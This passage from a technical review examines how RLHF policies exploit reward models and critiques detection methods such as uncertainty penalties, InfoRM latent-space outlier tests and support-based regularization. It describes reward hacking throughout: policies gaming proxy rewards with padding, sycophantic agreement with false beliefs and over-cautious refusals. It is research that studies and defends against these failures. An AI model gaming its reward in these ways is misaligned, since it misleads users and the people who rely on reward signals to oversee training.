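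To check the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, mislabelling 30% of the pairs at random. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. Every 10 steps they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the sampled responses. On both dialogue and Reddit summaries, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on the summaries, and an ensemble of five did no better. Under AdvPO, the uncertainty stayed stable and the gold reward did not collapse.

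The result supports the idea that exploited responses are uncertain, but much of the relationship may exist only because the gap and the uncertainty both grew during training. Each would also correlate with anything else that changes steadily as the policy moves, such as response length. A stricter test would check whether, among responses from the same training step, the most overrated are also the most uncertain. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Their labels also had no systematic bias, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so the experiment left out the errors that the formula doesn't cover.

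They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty from similarity to training examples. It gave much the same signal on dialogue. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. The policy was evidently producing less familiar responses before the reward model began to overrate them.

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences and compared the final policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people settled the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table leaves out ties.

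| Comparison | Dialogue: wins and losses | Reddit summaries: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0% and 20.0% | 75% and 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% and 25.0% | 55% and 39% |
| Penalty on each response's uncertainty against PPO | 33.5% and 27.0% | 50% and 30% |
| Penalty on each response's uncertainty against a penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5% and 31.0% | 64% and 26% |

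Much of AdvPO's large advantage on the summaries comes from the reference responses. When PPO received the same references, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, which could be chance with 100 posts. The third row isolates the uncertainty estimate better. The lead there is probably real on the summaries, but on dialogue it is 67 wins to 54 losses, which could easily be chance.

AdvPO's gain over PPO may also have come partly from how Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which is risky when the policy is exploiting that reward. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with high reward and no continuing rise in uncertainty. The same uncertainty estimate could be used to choose a checkpoint for any policy.

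### Reward models that output a distribution

A different approach replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) describes several designs. Bayesian last-layer methods keep a distribution over the output weights, which gives a normal distribution for each response's reward in closed form. Quantile regression learns the shape of the reward distribution, which may have several peaks, and the policy can then optimize a low quantile. A third design extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the model outputs a reward distribution, whose spread serves as the penalty.

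Optimization still needs one number per response. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who may replace the model's distribution $p$ with a less favourable one, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst expected reward, including that cost, is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this is exactly

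$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective reward is 1.875 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.75 for $\beta = 0.1$. The effective reward approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest possible score as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty for $\beta$, so that the strength of the uncertainty penalty would not need separate tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

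The normal formula can penalize a response far too much when the scores are skewed. Four reward models scored the earlier response 5, 1, 1 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, its exact effective reward is 1.28, but the formula gives the mean minus half the variance, which is 0.50 and lower than any of the four scores.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for normal scores, so uncertainty raises a response's reward. This version follows from treating the reward as an ordinary Bayesian unknown and averaging over it. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty for uncertainty. The case for one also assumes that optimization turns uncertainty into overrating, which is a form of the winner's curse.

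Hahami and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, and the formula is only as reliable as the distribution it starts from. They stress that the variance must track epistemic uncertainty. They argue that ordinary preference labels make this harder, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can both be recorded as "A is better". They recommend collecting annotators' confidence and training with a loss that preserves it.

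The spread of a learned reward distribution may reflect disagreement among annotators instead of epistemic uncertainty. The same network also predicts both the mean and the spread, so it extrapolates both for an unfamiliar response, and the spread may be small where the mean is most wrong. Estimates based on $M$ avoid this second problem because they grow with distance in any direction the data didn't cover.

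### Why labelling bias escapes the penalty

None of these estimates can warn about an error that annotators make consistently. The reason is easiest to see in Bayesian linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of features plus random noise. If the noise has a known variance $s^2$ and the weights start with independent normal priors of variance $\tau^2$, the covariance of the weights after training is

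$$s^2\Big(\sum_i f_i f_i^\top + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The labels do not appear in this expression. The expression depends on which responses the annotators judged and how noisy their judgements were, so it would be the same if every label's sign were reversed. The variance of the Gaussian process that Zhang and colleagues tested has the same property.

Suppose a feature equals 1 in each of 10,000 training examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and annotators rate responses with this feature 0.3 too high on average. The reward model learns to overrate the feature by about 0.3. The standard error of the weight is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so a penalty of two standard errors removes 0.02 of the 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data, with a prior too weak to noticeably change the results.

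| Training examples | Standard error | Penalty of two standard errors | Overrating that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.237 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.298 |

More data makes the penalty less useful here. With 10,000 examples, removing the bias would take a penalty of 30 standard errors. The same multiple would subtract 3 points, ten times the bias, from a response whose main feature had only 100 examples.

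The penalty can even increase the effect of the bias. Suppose one response has the overrated feature, and an equally good one has a main feature that annotators judged fairly, but only 100 times. The reward model scores the first response 0.3 higher. A penalty of two standard errors lowers the first score by only 0.02 and the second by 0.2, so the gap grows to 0.48.

Such a penalty needs the reward's expected error to be bounded by an increasing function of uncertainty, an assumption that Singha (2026) states explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. In the example, the bound would have to be at least 0.3 at a standard error of 0.01, and no smaller for any less certain response. It would hold, but it could not be used to identify the responses with large errors.

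Reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss, and there the labels do affect the uncertainty a little. For fixed features, the information that the comparisons provide about the weights is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of a pair and $p_i$ is the fitted probability that annotators prefer the first response. Labels enter only through $p_i$. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs one response has a certain feature and the other lacks it, and that the responses are equally good. If annotators choose fairly, $p_i = 0.5$ and the standard error is 0.020. A bias of 0.3 raises the probability to 57%, and the standard error is still 0.020. A penalty of two standard errors removes 0.04, or about 13% of the bias.

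When labels are very lopsided, the penalty removes an even smaller share of the bias, even though the uncertainty is higher. If annotators choose the feature 99% of the time, $p_i(1-p_i)$ falls to about 0.01 and the standard error rises to 0.10, but the bias is 4.6, so the penalty removes about 4% of it.

In real reward models, the labels can affect the uncertainty in two ways, which further weakens the analogy. Fine-tuning changes the features, so the labels also influence $M$ through the network that produces $f$. And if the label noise is unknown, the developer has to estimate it from the model's residuals, which depend on the labels. Neither effect would expose a consistent bias in the labels. The model can fit such a bias well, so the bias adds little to the residuals, and fine-tuning doesn't train the network to flag a feature that predicts the labels as suspect.

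### A penalty on prediction error

Yu and colleagues' penalty, which moved the wrong laundry answer from first place to 996th, uses a second, smaller network, called the predictor, to estimate how familiar a response is. They train the predictor to reproduce features from the reward model's tenth layer on the policy's answers to GSM8K training questions. It should do well on similar answers and badly on others, so the squared error between its output and the real features serves as the uncertainty estimate. The penalty reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where its predictor has high error.

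The predictor trains without preference labels or correct answers. It uses the reward model's representation of a response to measure whether the response resembles what the policy usually writes. The table gives the accuracy of the response each rule selected from 512 candidates in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
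| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems. The predictor saw only GSM8K answers, so the last two columns test it on unfamiliar questions.

The features matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9% on GSM8K, whatever the weight on the penalty. More accurate predictors also led to slightly worse selections. Full-size predictors had about half the reconstruction error of lightweight ones, but the accuracy of the selected answers was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lightweight predictors. Yu and colleagues think that a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, which removes the signal. The estimate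 thus depends on how poorly a particular network generalizes, and that network is not guaranteed to generalize poorly on the same responses as the reward model.

The gains could arise because responses that exploit the reward model are unusual, as the off-support account predicts. They could also arise because typical answers tend to be right, regardless of how the reward model scores them. If many independent attempts at a problem look alike, that alone is some evidence that they are correct, and choosing the most typical attempt works somewhat like a majority vote.

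Selecting responses without using the reward helps to separate these explanations. A rule that only avoids exploits should be about as accurate as a random draw. Yu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a random draw, but their results set an upper limit on it. They tested between 1 and 512 candidates, and with one candidate every rule returns the same response, which is a random draw. Apart from sampling error, a random draw therefore can't be more accurate than selection by reward was at its best number of candidates.

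On BigBench-Hard, that best accuracy was 17.3%, and the penalty alone reached 22.1%. Typical answers, chosen without a reward model, were therefore right more often than random ones. On the other two sets, the penalty alone beat the best accuracy by a point or less, which is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the combined rule gained 9.6 points over the reward alone and the penalty alone gained 8.8, so most of the improvement could have come from dropping the reward.

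Answer format complicates both explanations. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, but some ignore the required format, and the penalty filters those out. If the automatic check misses answers that lack the format's answer marker, the penalty raises measured accuracy by selecting answers that the check can detect. In one of their examples, a $100 loan carries 2% interest a month for three months. The response with the high reward treats the rate as annual, calculates $5 of interest and omits the marker. The response selected with the penalty gives the correct $6 and includes the marker. Because the wrong reasoning and the missing marker occur in the same response, it is unclear from this example which of them affected the predictor's output.

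A more informative test would be whether, among the responses with the highest rewards, the unfamiliar ones are wrong more often than the familiar ones. If familiarity predicts accuracy equally well among responses with middling rewards, it is a general sign of correctness and provides little evidence about exploitation.

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting. Responses are points in a high-dimensional space, and the true reward depends only on a small subspace of typical directions. The reward model is exactly right within that subspace, and all its errors lie in the remaining directions. The predictor learns from data in the subspace, so its error measures how far a response lies outside it. Under these assumptions, plain best-of-n falls short of the best available response by a fixed fraction even as n grows without limit, while the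 penalized version's shortfall shrinks to zero. The setting assumes the off-support account. If the reward model overrated some direction inside the subspace, the penalty there would be close to zero and the guarantee would fail.

### Testing for support directly

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, ask whether a response could have come from the reward model's training data, rather than how uncertain the model is. They model the distribution of the next token (a word or part of a word) in the preference data, $p_D(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the text so far. A token is supported if $p_D(a \mid s) > 0$, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. They get both the reward and these probabilities from one network by keeping the language model's original output layer alongside the new one that outputs the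 reward. Since a network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, any practical version needs a cut-off above zero.

Their test bears directly on the off-support account. They collected the responses that a policy produced throughout RLHF, paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and a gold reward model scored the same one higher. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

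The comparison measures position and error on the same optimized responses, which few other experiments do. But unsupported responses were more common later in training, after the policy had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates. Some of the drop in agreement may come from that selection rather than the lack of support. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating. Even among supported pairs, the proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time.

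Length may also contribute, because a single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 10% of 100-token responses would count as unsupported, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. RLHF often lengthens responses, so the unsupported category may partly measure length.

Dai and colleagues' training method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, changes how the algorithm values each token. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect after writing token $a$. Their rule updates it as

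$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } p_D(a\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text after the new token, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value possible. A supported token loses value only if the policy might follow it with an unsupported one. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

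Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage over KL penalties, ensembles and uncertainty estimates, which also lower the rewards of responses that the reward model can judge well. They report that the method prevented overoptimization better than those baselines. The fairly judged response with only 100 examples, which lost 0.2 points in the calculation above, would lose nothing with this method.

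The overrated response would not be penalised either. Within the supported region, the method maximises the proxy reward without correcting it, and the "best" supported policy in its convergence proof is the one with the highest proxy reward. A policy trained this way could still learn to agree with users' false beliefs as often as the reward model favoured, since each word of an agreeable reply is one we would expect from the preference data.

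## Outliers in the reward model's latent space

Dai and colleagues used a response's wording, token by token, to judge whether it was familiar. Another approach is to check whether the reward model's internal representation of the response is an outlier. The main evidence comes from InfoRM, a reward model trained to compress that representation, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *InfoRM*. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added a statistical test that identifies outliers by their distance from other responses in the latent space, and a training penalty based on the same distance.

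### A reward model with an information bottleneck

InfoRM has two parts. The encoder, a language model with a new output layer, turns a prompt and response into 128 or 256 means $m$ and as many standard deviations $\tau$. These define a normal distribution, from which the model draws the latent representation

$$s = m + \tau\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

The decoder, a small neural network $g$, turns $s$ into the reward.

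The training objective is meant to keep whatever predicts the annotators' choices and discard everything else. Write $T$ for the text (prompt and response), $L$ for the annotators' choice, $S$ for the representation and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The objective is

$$\max\; I(S;L) - \beta\, I(T;S \mid L).$$

The first term rewards a representation that predicts which response annotators preferred. The second charges for anything else the representation retains about the text, at a price set by $\beta$. Both quantities are too hard to compute for a large network, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, it is

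$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_w,\tau_w^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_l,\tau_l^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the standard Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. The penalty in brackets is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text, but then $s$ is pure noise.

For example, one dimension might have a mean of 2 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for this dimension is 0.46 per pair. If the two responses would otherwise score equally and the dimension gives the preferred one a three-point lead, the log-likelihood rises by 0.64, so keeping the dimension improves the objective. If other dimensions already provide a one-point lead, extending it to three points adds only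 0.26, which is less than the penalty, so dropping the dimension is better.

The bottleneck can discard length in this way because length, though it may predict the annotators' choices, adds little once the representation captures how detailed a response is. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model. In the 2024 paper's simulations, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the gold reward. That reward fell late in training against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy but kept rising with InfoRM, even with a quarter of the labels reversed.

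The bottleneck keeps information that helps predict the annotators' recorded choices, whether or not those choices were right. If annotators reliably favour agreement with the user, training pushes the encoder to keep information about agreement. A factual error that annotators can't detect doesn't help predict their choices, so training pushes the encoder to discard it. A true answer and a false one could then have the same representation, and no measure of distance in the latent space would distinguish them.

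### From distance to a flag

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data vary little. The test in the 2025 paper has four steps:

1. Encode a set of SFT responses and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their representations.
2. Encode each response from the optimized policy and calculate its distance, $D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$.
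3. Convert $D^2$ into a p-value. If the SFT representations are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is the share of that distribution above the observed value.
4. Flag every response with a p-value below 0.01. The flagged share is the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP).

With 128 dimensions, the test flags a response when $D^2$ exceeds about 168 (a distance of about 13.0). The average $D^2$ of the SFT responses equals the number of dimensions, so a typical SFT response has a distance of about 11.3. Hardly any response is near the centre, because small deviations add up across 128 dimensions.

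Because the test pools all the dimensions, it can miss a large change in one of them. If the decoder were linear, the reward would depend on a single direction in the latent space. Optimization could then push responses along that direction until they scored three standard deviations above the SFT average, as only about one in 740 SFT responses does. If nothing else about the pushed responses changed, the test would flag about 4% of them. The push would have to reach about 6.4 standard deviations for the test to flag half.

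The p-values are also calculated as if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were known exactly. If a developer estimated them from 1,000 SFT responses, the test would flag about 14% of new SFT responses instead of 1%. Miao and colleagues also depart from the textbook test by keeping only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, to bring the distribution closer to normal, and by first applying a mapping that makes exploited responses stand out more. Changes in MOP during training are therefore more informative than its absolute level.

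A high MOP is still good evidence that the policy has moved away from the SFT policy, though it doesn't imply that the responses got worse. If the test really flags 1% of SFT responses, the inequality given earlier for reinforcement learning implies that a policy with a MOP of 50% has a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from the SFT policy.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues used a different measure, the *Cluster Separation Index*, which captures how far the optimized policy's responses as a group deviate in the latent space. Both papers propose using their measures to decide when to stop training.

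### Distances of exploited and normal responses

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each one on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. They then trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained policies with PPO on prompts from the same two sets. Their outlier analysis used prompts from 15 datasets.

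GPT-4 identified the exploited responses. Under its instructions, a response counted as exploited if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

Miao and colleagues report that, for all four models and all 15 datasets, exploited responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal responses from the same optimized policy. The normal responses stayed close to the SFT responses. Because both groups came from the same trained policy, training time alone can't explain the difference, as it might in the evidence for AdvPO, where uncertainty and overrating both increased during training. The results are plots that show a clear separation between the two distributions, but not how many exploits a threshold of 0.01 catches or how many normal responses it flags.

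The choice of distance mattered a lot. With Llama2 and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance. Cosine distances peaked sharply near zero for all kinds of response. Sahoo and colleagues used cosine distance to show that responses were near the average of the preference data, so that result may not mean much.

The contrast between the measures suggests that exploited responses differ from SFT responses in directions where SFT responses hardly vary. For example, suppose SFT responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 0.1 in another. A response that is 1 unit from the centre along the second dimension is closer to the centre than most SFT responses in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 10.

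### The labels and the reference distribution

GPT-4's criteria describe faults that are easy to see in the text and are probably rare in a fine-tuned chat model's output, so it is not very surprising that responses with these faults are unusual compared with the SFT policy's output. The criteria also leave out the proxy reward, which means a repetitive response counts as an exploit even if the reward model gave it a low score.

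GPT-4 would label a response as normal if it fluently endorsed a user's false belief or invented a convincing quotation. If many such responses lie among the SFT responses, the plots would look the same. Suppose that of 100 exploited responses, 40 have visible faults and 60 are persuasive but wrong. A detector that flags 38 of the 40 and none of the 60 would catch 95% of the exploits GPT-4 labels, but only 38% of all 100. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that GPT-4's labels agree closely with human judgement, but people who applied the same three criteria would miss persuasive errors too.

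The test measures distance from SFT responses, which in these experiments were quite different from the preference data. The SFT policies were trained on ChatGPT conversations, while the responses in the comparisons came from Anthropic's models. Exploitation was most persistent on harmlessness prompts, where some remained even with InfoRM. Harmlessness comparisons probably include many cautious refusals, and annotators probably often preferred them. An over-cautious refusal could therefore be far from the SFT responses but close to the preference data, like the apologies in the earlier "near and confident" example. Encoding the preference data and measuring distances from it as well would test this directly.

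### The same responses in a standard reward model

Miao and colleagues also plotted responses in the latent space of a standard reward model, which has no bottleneck. The outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to the responses GPT-4 labelled as exploited. The 2024 paper also reported that the pattern was absent without the bottleneck. Miao and colleagues conclude that their test and penalty apply only in InfoRM's latent space.

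This finding complicates the off-support account. On Llama2, the standard reward model and InfoRM were trained on the same comparisons and had about the same accuracy on held-out ones (73.6% and 73.7% on helpfulness, 72.3% and 72.7% on harmlessness). But exploited responses were outliers in only one of the two latent spaces. So whether a response is an outlier depends on the encoder as well as on the response and the data, and being an outlier doesn't by itself show that the response lies outside the training data.

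The finding also means that the warning may have to come from a model other than the one being exploited. Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to encode responses from policies trained against a standard reward model. MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply in the later stages, when GPT-4's assessments of the policies also deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues did find a signal in the features of ordinary reward models, but they averaged over many responses, and an average can rise even when individual outliers don't reliably indicate exploitation.

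It's not clear that the information penalty produces the outliers. The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 has 4,096 features, many more than InfoRM's 128 or 256, and distances are harder to estimate in so many dimensions. The evidence on the standard model also comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort the distances between groups. A useful control would be a reward model with a 128-dimensional layer and $\beta = 0$. If responses that exploit the model were outliers there too, the smaller layer would be enough to explain the result.

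### Penalizing the distance

If exploited responses are far from SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space, subtracting the distance from the reward should discourage them. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, a typical SFT response with 128 latent dimensions loses 1.13 points. The push of three standard deviations in the earlier example increases that loss by only 0.04, so the penalty mainly affects responses well outside the SFT cloud.

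The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy trained with the distance penalty and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties. All the policies were trained against InfoRM.

| Base model | Against no penalty, helpfulness | Against no penalty, harmlessness | Against a KL penalty, helpfulness | Against a KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% and 24.2% | 39.2% and 16.3% | 57.0% and 13.0% | 30.0% and 24.2% |
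| Mistral-7B | 31.5% and 19.4% | 42.0% and 20.3% | 50.7% and 15.9% | 33.3% and 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% and 28.1% | 34.8% and 19.6% | 51.2% and 17.0% | 31.6% and 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% and 20.8% | 43.6% and 17.9% | 62.4% and 16.8% | 32.0% and 26.0% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM had left some exploitation. Its lead over no penalty there was 15 to 26 percentage points. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues reduced the risk of exploitation by training on two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. The lead on harmlessness then fell to 9 points, as we would expect if the penalty works by suppressing exploits.

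The distance penalty and a KL penalty performed similarly on harmlessness prompts, but the distance penalty was far better on helpfulness. A KL penalty discourages every change in token probabilities, whereas the distance penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the reward model's representation of the response is not an outlier. Miao and colleagues tuned the strength of the KL penalty by hand, so some of the gap may depend on that choice. Still, the result suggests that distance in this latent space separates harmful changes from useful ones better than token probabilities do.

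MOP is less convincing as a measure of the penalty's success. Miao and colleagues found that it stayed low for $\gamma \ge 0.1$ and rose for weaker penalties, consistent with the setting that gave the best win rate. But the penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP is based on, so MOP would also be low if the policy had found exploits within the region that SFT responses occupy.

Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training early against a standard reward model. The resulting policy was better than both one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. Quality declined late in these runs, so other rules for stopping early might have worked too. A comparison with stopping at a fixed KL divergence would show how much the latent signal adds to knowing how far the policy has moved.

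### Is the penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the penalty. They claim it is equivalent to pessimistic optimization against the worst plausible reward model, as in AdvPO.

The proof starts with a linear reward, $\theta^\top h$, where $h$ is the feature vector of a response. It assumes that the true weights $\theta^*$ lie close to the fitted weights $\hat\theta$:

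$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{pref}}\, (\theta^*-\hat\theta) \le B, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{pref}} = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is again the difference between the feature vectors of a pair. The next step replaces $\Sigma_{\text{pref}}$ with twice the corresponding matrix for SFT responses, $\Sigma_{\text{SFT}} = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$. Leaving out the factor of two, which only rescales the penalty, the lowest plausible reward for a response is

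$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_{\text{SFT}}^{-1} h}.$$

Finally, the proof measures features from the SFT average instead of zero, which gives the distance penalty. This penalty has the same form as the feature-covariance uncertainty of Zhang and colleagues, but uses SFT responses in place of preference data.

That substitution is the weakest step. It requires the responses in the preference data to be independent draws from the SFT policy. Miao and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because developers often collect comparisons of SFT responses, but the responses compared in their own experiments came from other models.

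Two responses to the same prompt are not independent either. They share a topic, and whatever they share cancels in the difference $d_i$. If a feature has a variance of 9 between prompts and 1 between responses to the same prompt, its differences have a variance of 2, but the proof assumes 20. The penalty would then understate the uncertainty in that feature by a factor of about 3.2.

The proof also assumes that the reward is linear in the latent representation, which need not be true because InfoRM's decoder is a neural network. And it treats the worst case for a policy's average reward as equal to the average of the worst cases for its responses, although the average of the worst cases is usually lower, as in the earlier humour example.

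The penalty also responds to new data differently in the proof and in the method. In the proof, $\Sigma_{\text{SFT}}$ sums over as many responses as there are comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would reduce the penalty by a factor of about 3.2. In the method, $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, which does not grow with the amount of data, and the developer tunes $\gamma$. A million new comparisons of over-cautious refusals could make the reward model's scores for refusals very precise, but the penalty on them would change only if retraining changed the encoder. The penalty therefore measures distance from the SFT responses rather than epistemic uncertainty. Even if the equivalence held exactly, the penalty would miss consistent bias in the labels, as other uncertainty penalties do.

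### Hidden states of the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) reports a separation between responses that exploit the reward model and normal ones in the policy's own hidden states (its internal activations). The researchers took 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They ran every prompt and response through Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last-layer hidden states over all tokens, and calculated the cosine similarity between responses. Across the full set, the average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

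These numbers show that the groups differ, but not which one is unusual, because the comparison has no reference distribution, such as SFT responses or the preference data. The lower similarity among exploited responses suggests that they are more scattered, which is weak evidence that they are outliers.

Sorting responses by hand into clear examples also makes some separation likely, since any two visibly different kinds of text should produce different hidden states. In a related test on UltraFeedback responses, the researchers found that two responses had less similar hidden states when their rewards were further apart. Responses that exploit the reward model might therefore differ from normal ones only because they score higher. Comparing them with responses that deserve equally high scores would rule this out.

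A practical drawback of using hidden states as a detector is that they change as the policy trains. They differed significantly when the researchers passed identical responses through the policy after 60, 120, 180 and 240 training steps. A reference distribution recorded at the start would gradually become outdated, and a familiar response could begin to look unusual. InfoRM avoids this problem because its encoder stays fixed while the policy trains.

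The paper mainly proposes feeding the hidden states into the reward model and updating its scoring layers during training. On 1,024 test comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and 78.6% with Llama3-8B. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama3 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 38.2% to 26.4%, so the states evidently contain useful information about quality. But each update uses the response the reward model scores highest as the preferred example and the one it scores lowest as the rejected example. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the update trains the reward model to favour it even more.

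## How to measure whether exploited responses stand out

Optimization leads a policy to produce responses that the SFT policy rarely produced, and some of them are improvements. A difference between exploited responses and SFT samples may therefore reflect novelty or high scores instead of exploitation. A direct test compares exploited and non-exploited responses from the same policy, for the same prompts and at similar proxy reward.

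### Recall, precision and matching

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses and 100 of them exploit the reward model. A detector flags 60 of the exploits and 240 of the other 900 responses. Its recall, the share of exploits that it flags, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its flags that fall on exploits, is 60 out of 300, or 20%. Although four in five flags are false alarms, a flagged response is still more likely to be an exploit than an unflagged one, since only about 6% of unflagged responses are exploits.

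Recall and precision don't show what a detector responds to. The table splits the same 1,000 responses by proxy reward and length, and shows what two hypothetical detectors flag in each group. Both detectors have 60% recall and 20% precision.

| Group | Exploited | Not exploited | Flags from detector A (exploited, not exploited) | Flags from detector B (exploited, not exploited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
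| Long, high proxy reward | 80 | 120 | 56 and 84 | 58 and 12 |
| All others | 20 | 780 | 4 and 156 | 2 and 228 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 60 and 240 | 60 and 240 |

Detector A flags 70% of the long, high-scoring responses and 20% of the others. Within each group, it flags exploits and non-exploits at the same rate, so it appears able to detect exploits only because most of them are long and high-scoring. Detector B is much better than you would conclude from its totals. Among long, high-scoring responses, it finds 58 of the 80 exploits, and 83% of its flags are correct. Nearly all its false alarms are on responses that optimization would be less likely to favour.

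If the proxy reward is quality plus error, two responses with the same proxy reward whose quality differs by 2 points also have reward model errors that differ by 2 points. Because their scores are equal, the score can't explain any difference in the out-of-distribution signal between them.

Matching on length is more debatable, because length is sometimes the exploit. If a policy pads its summaries, comparing them with good summaries of the same length shows whether the detector picks up anything besides length, but hides that the padded summaries are unusually long. It makes sense to report the result both with and without length matching.

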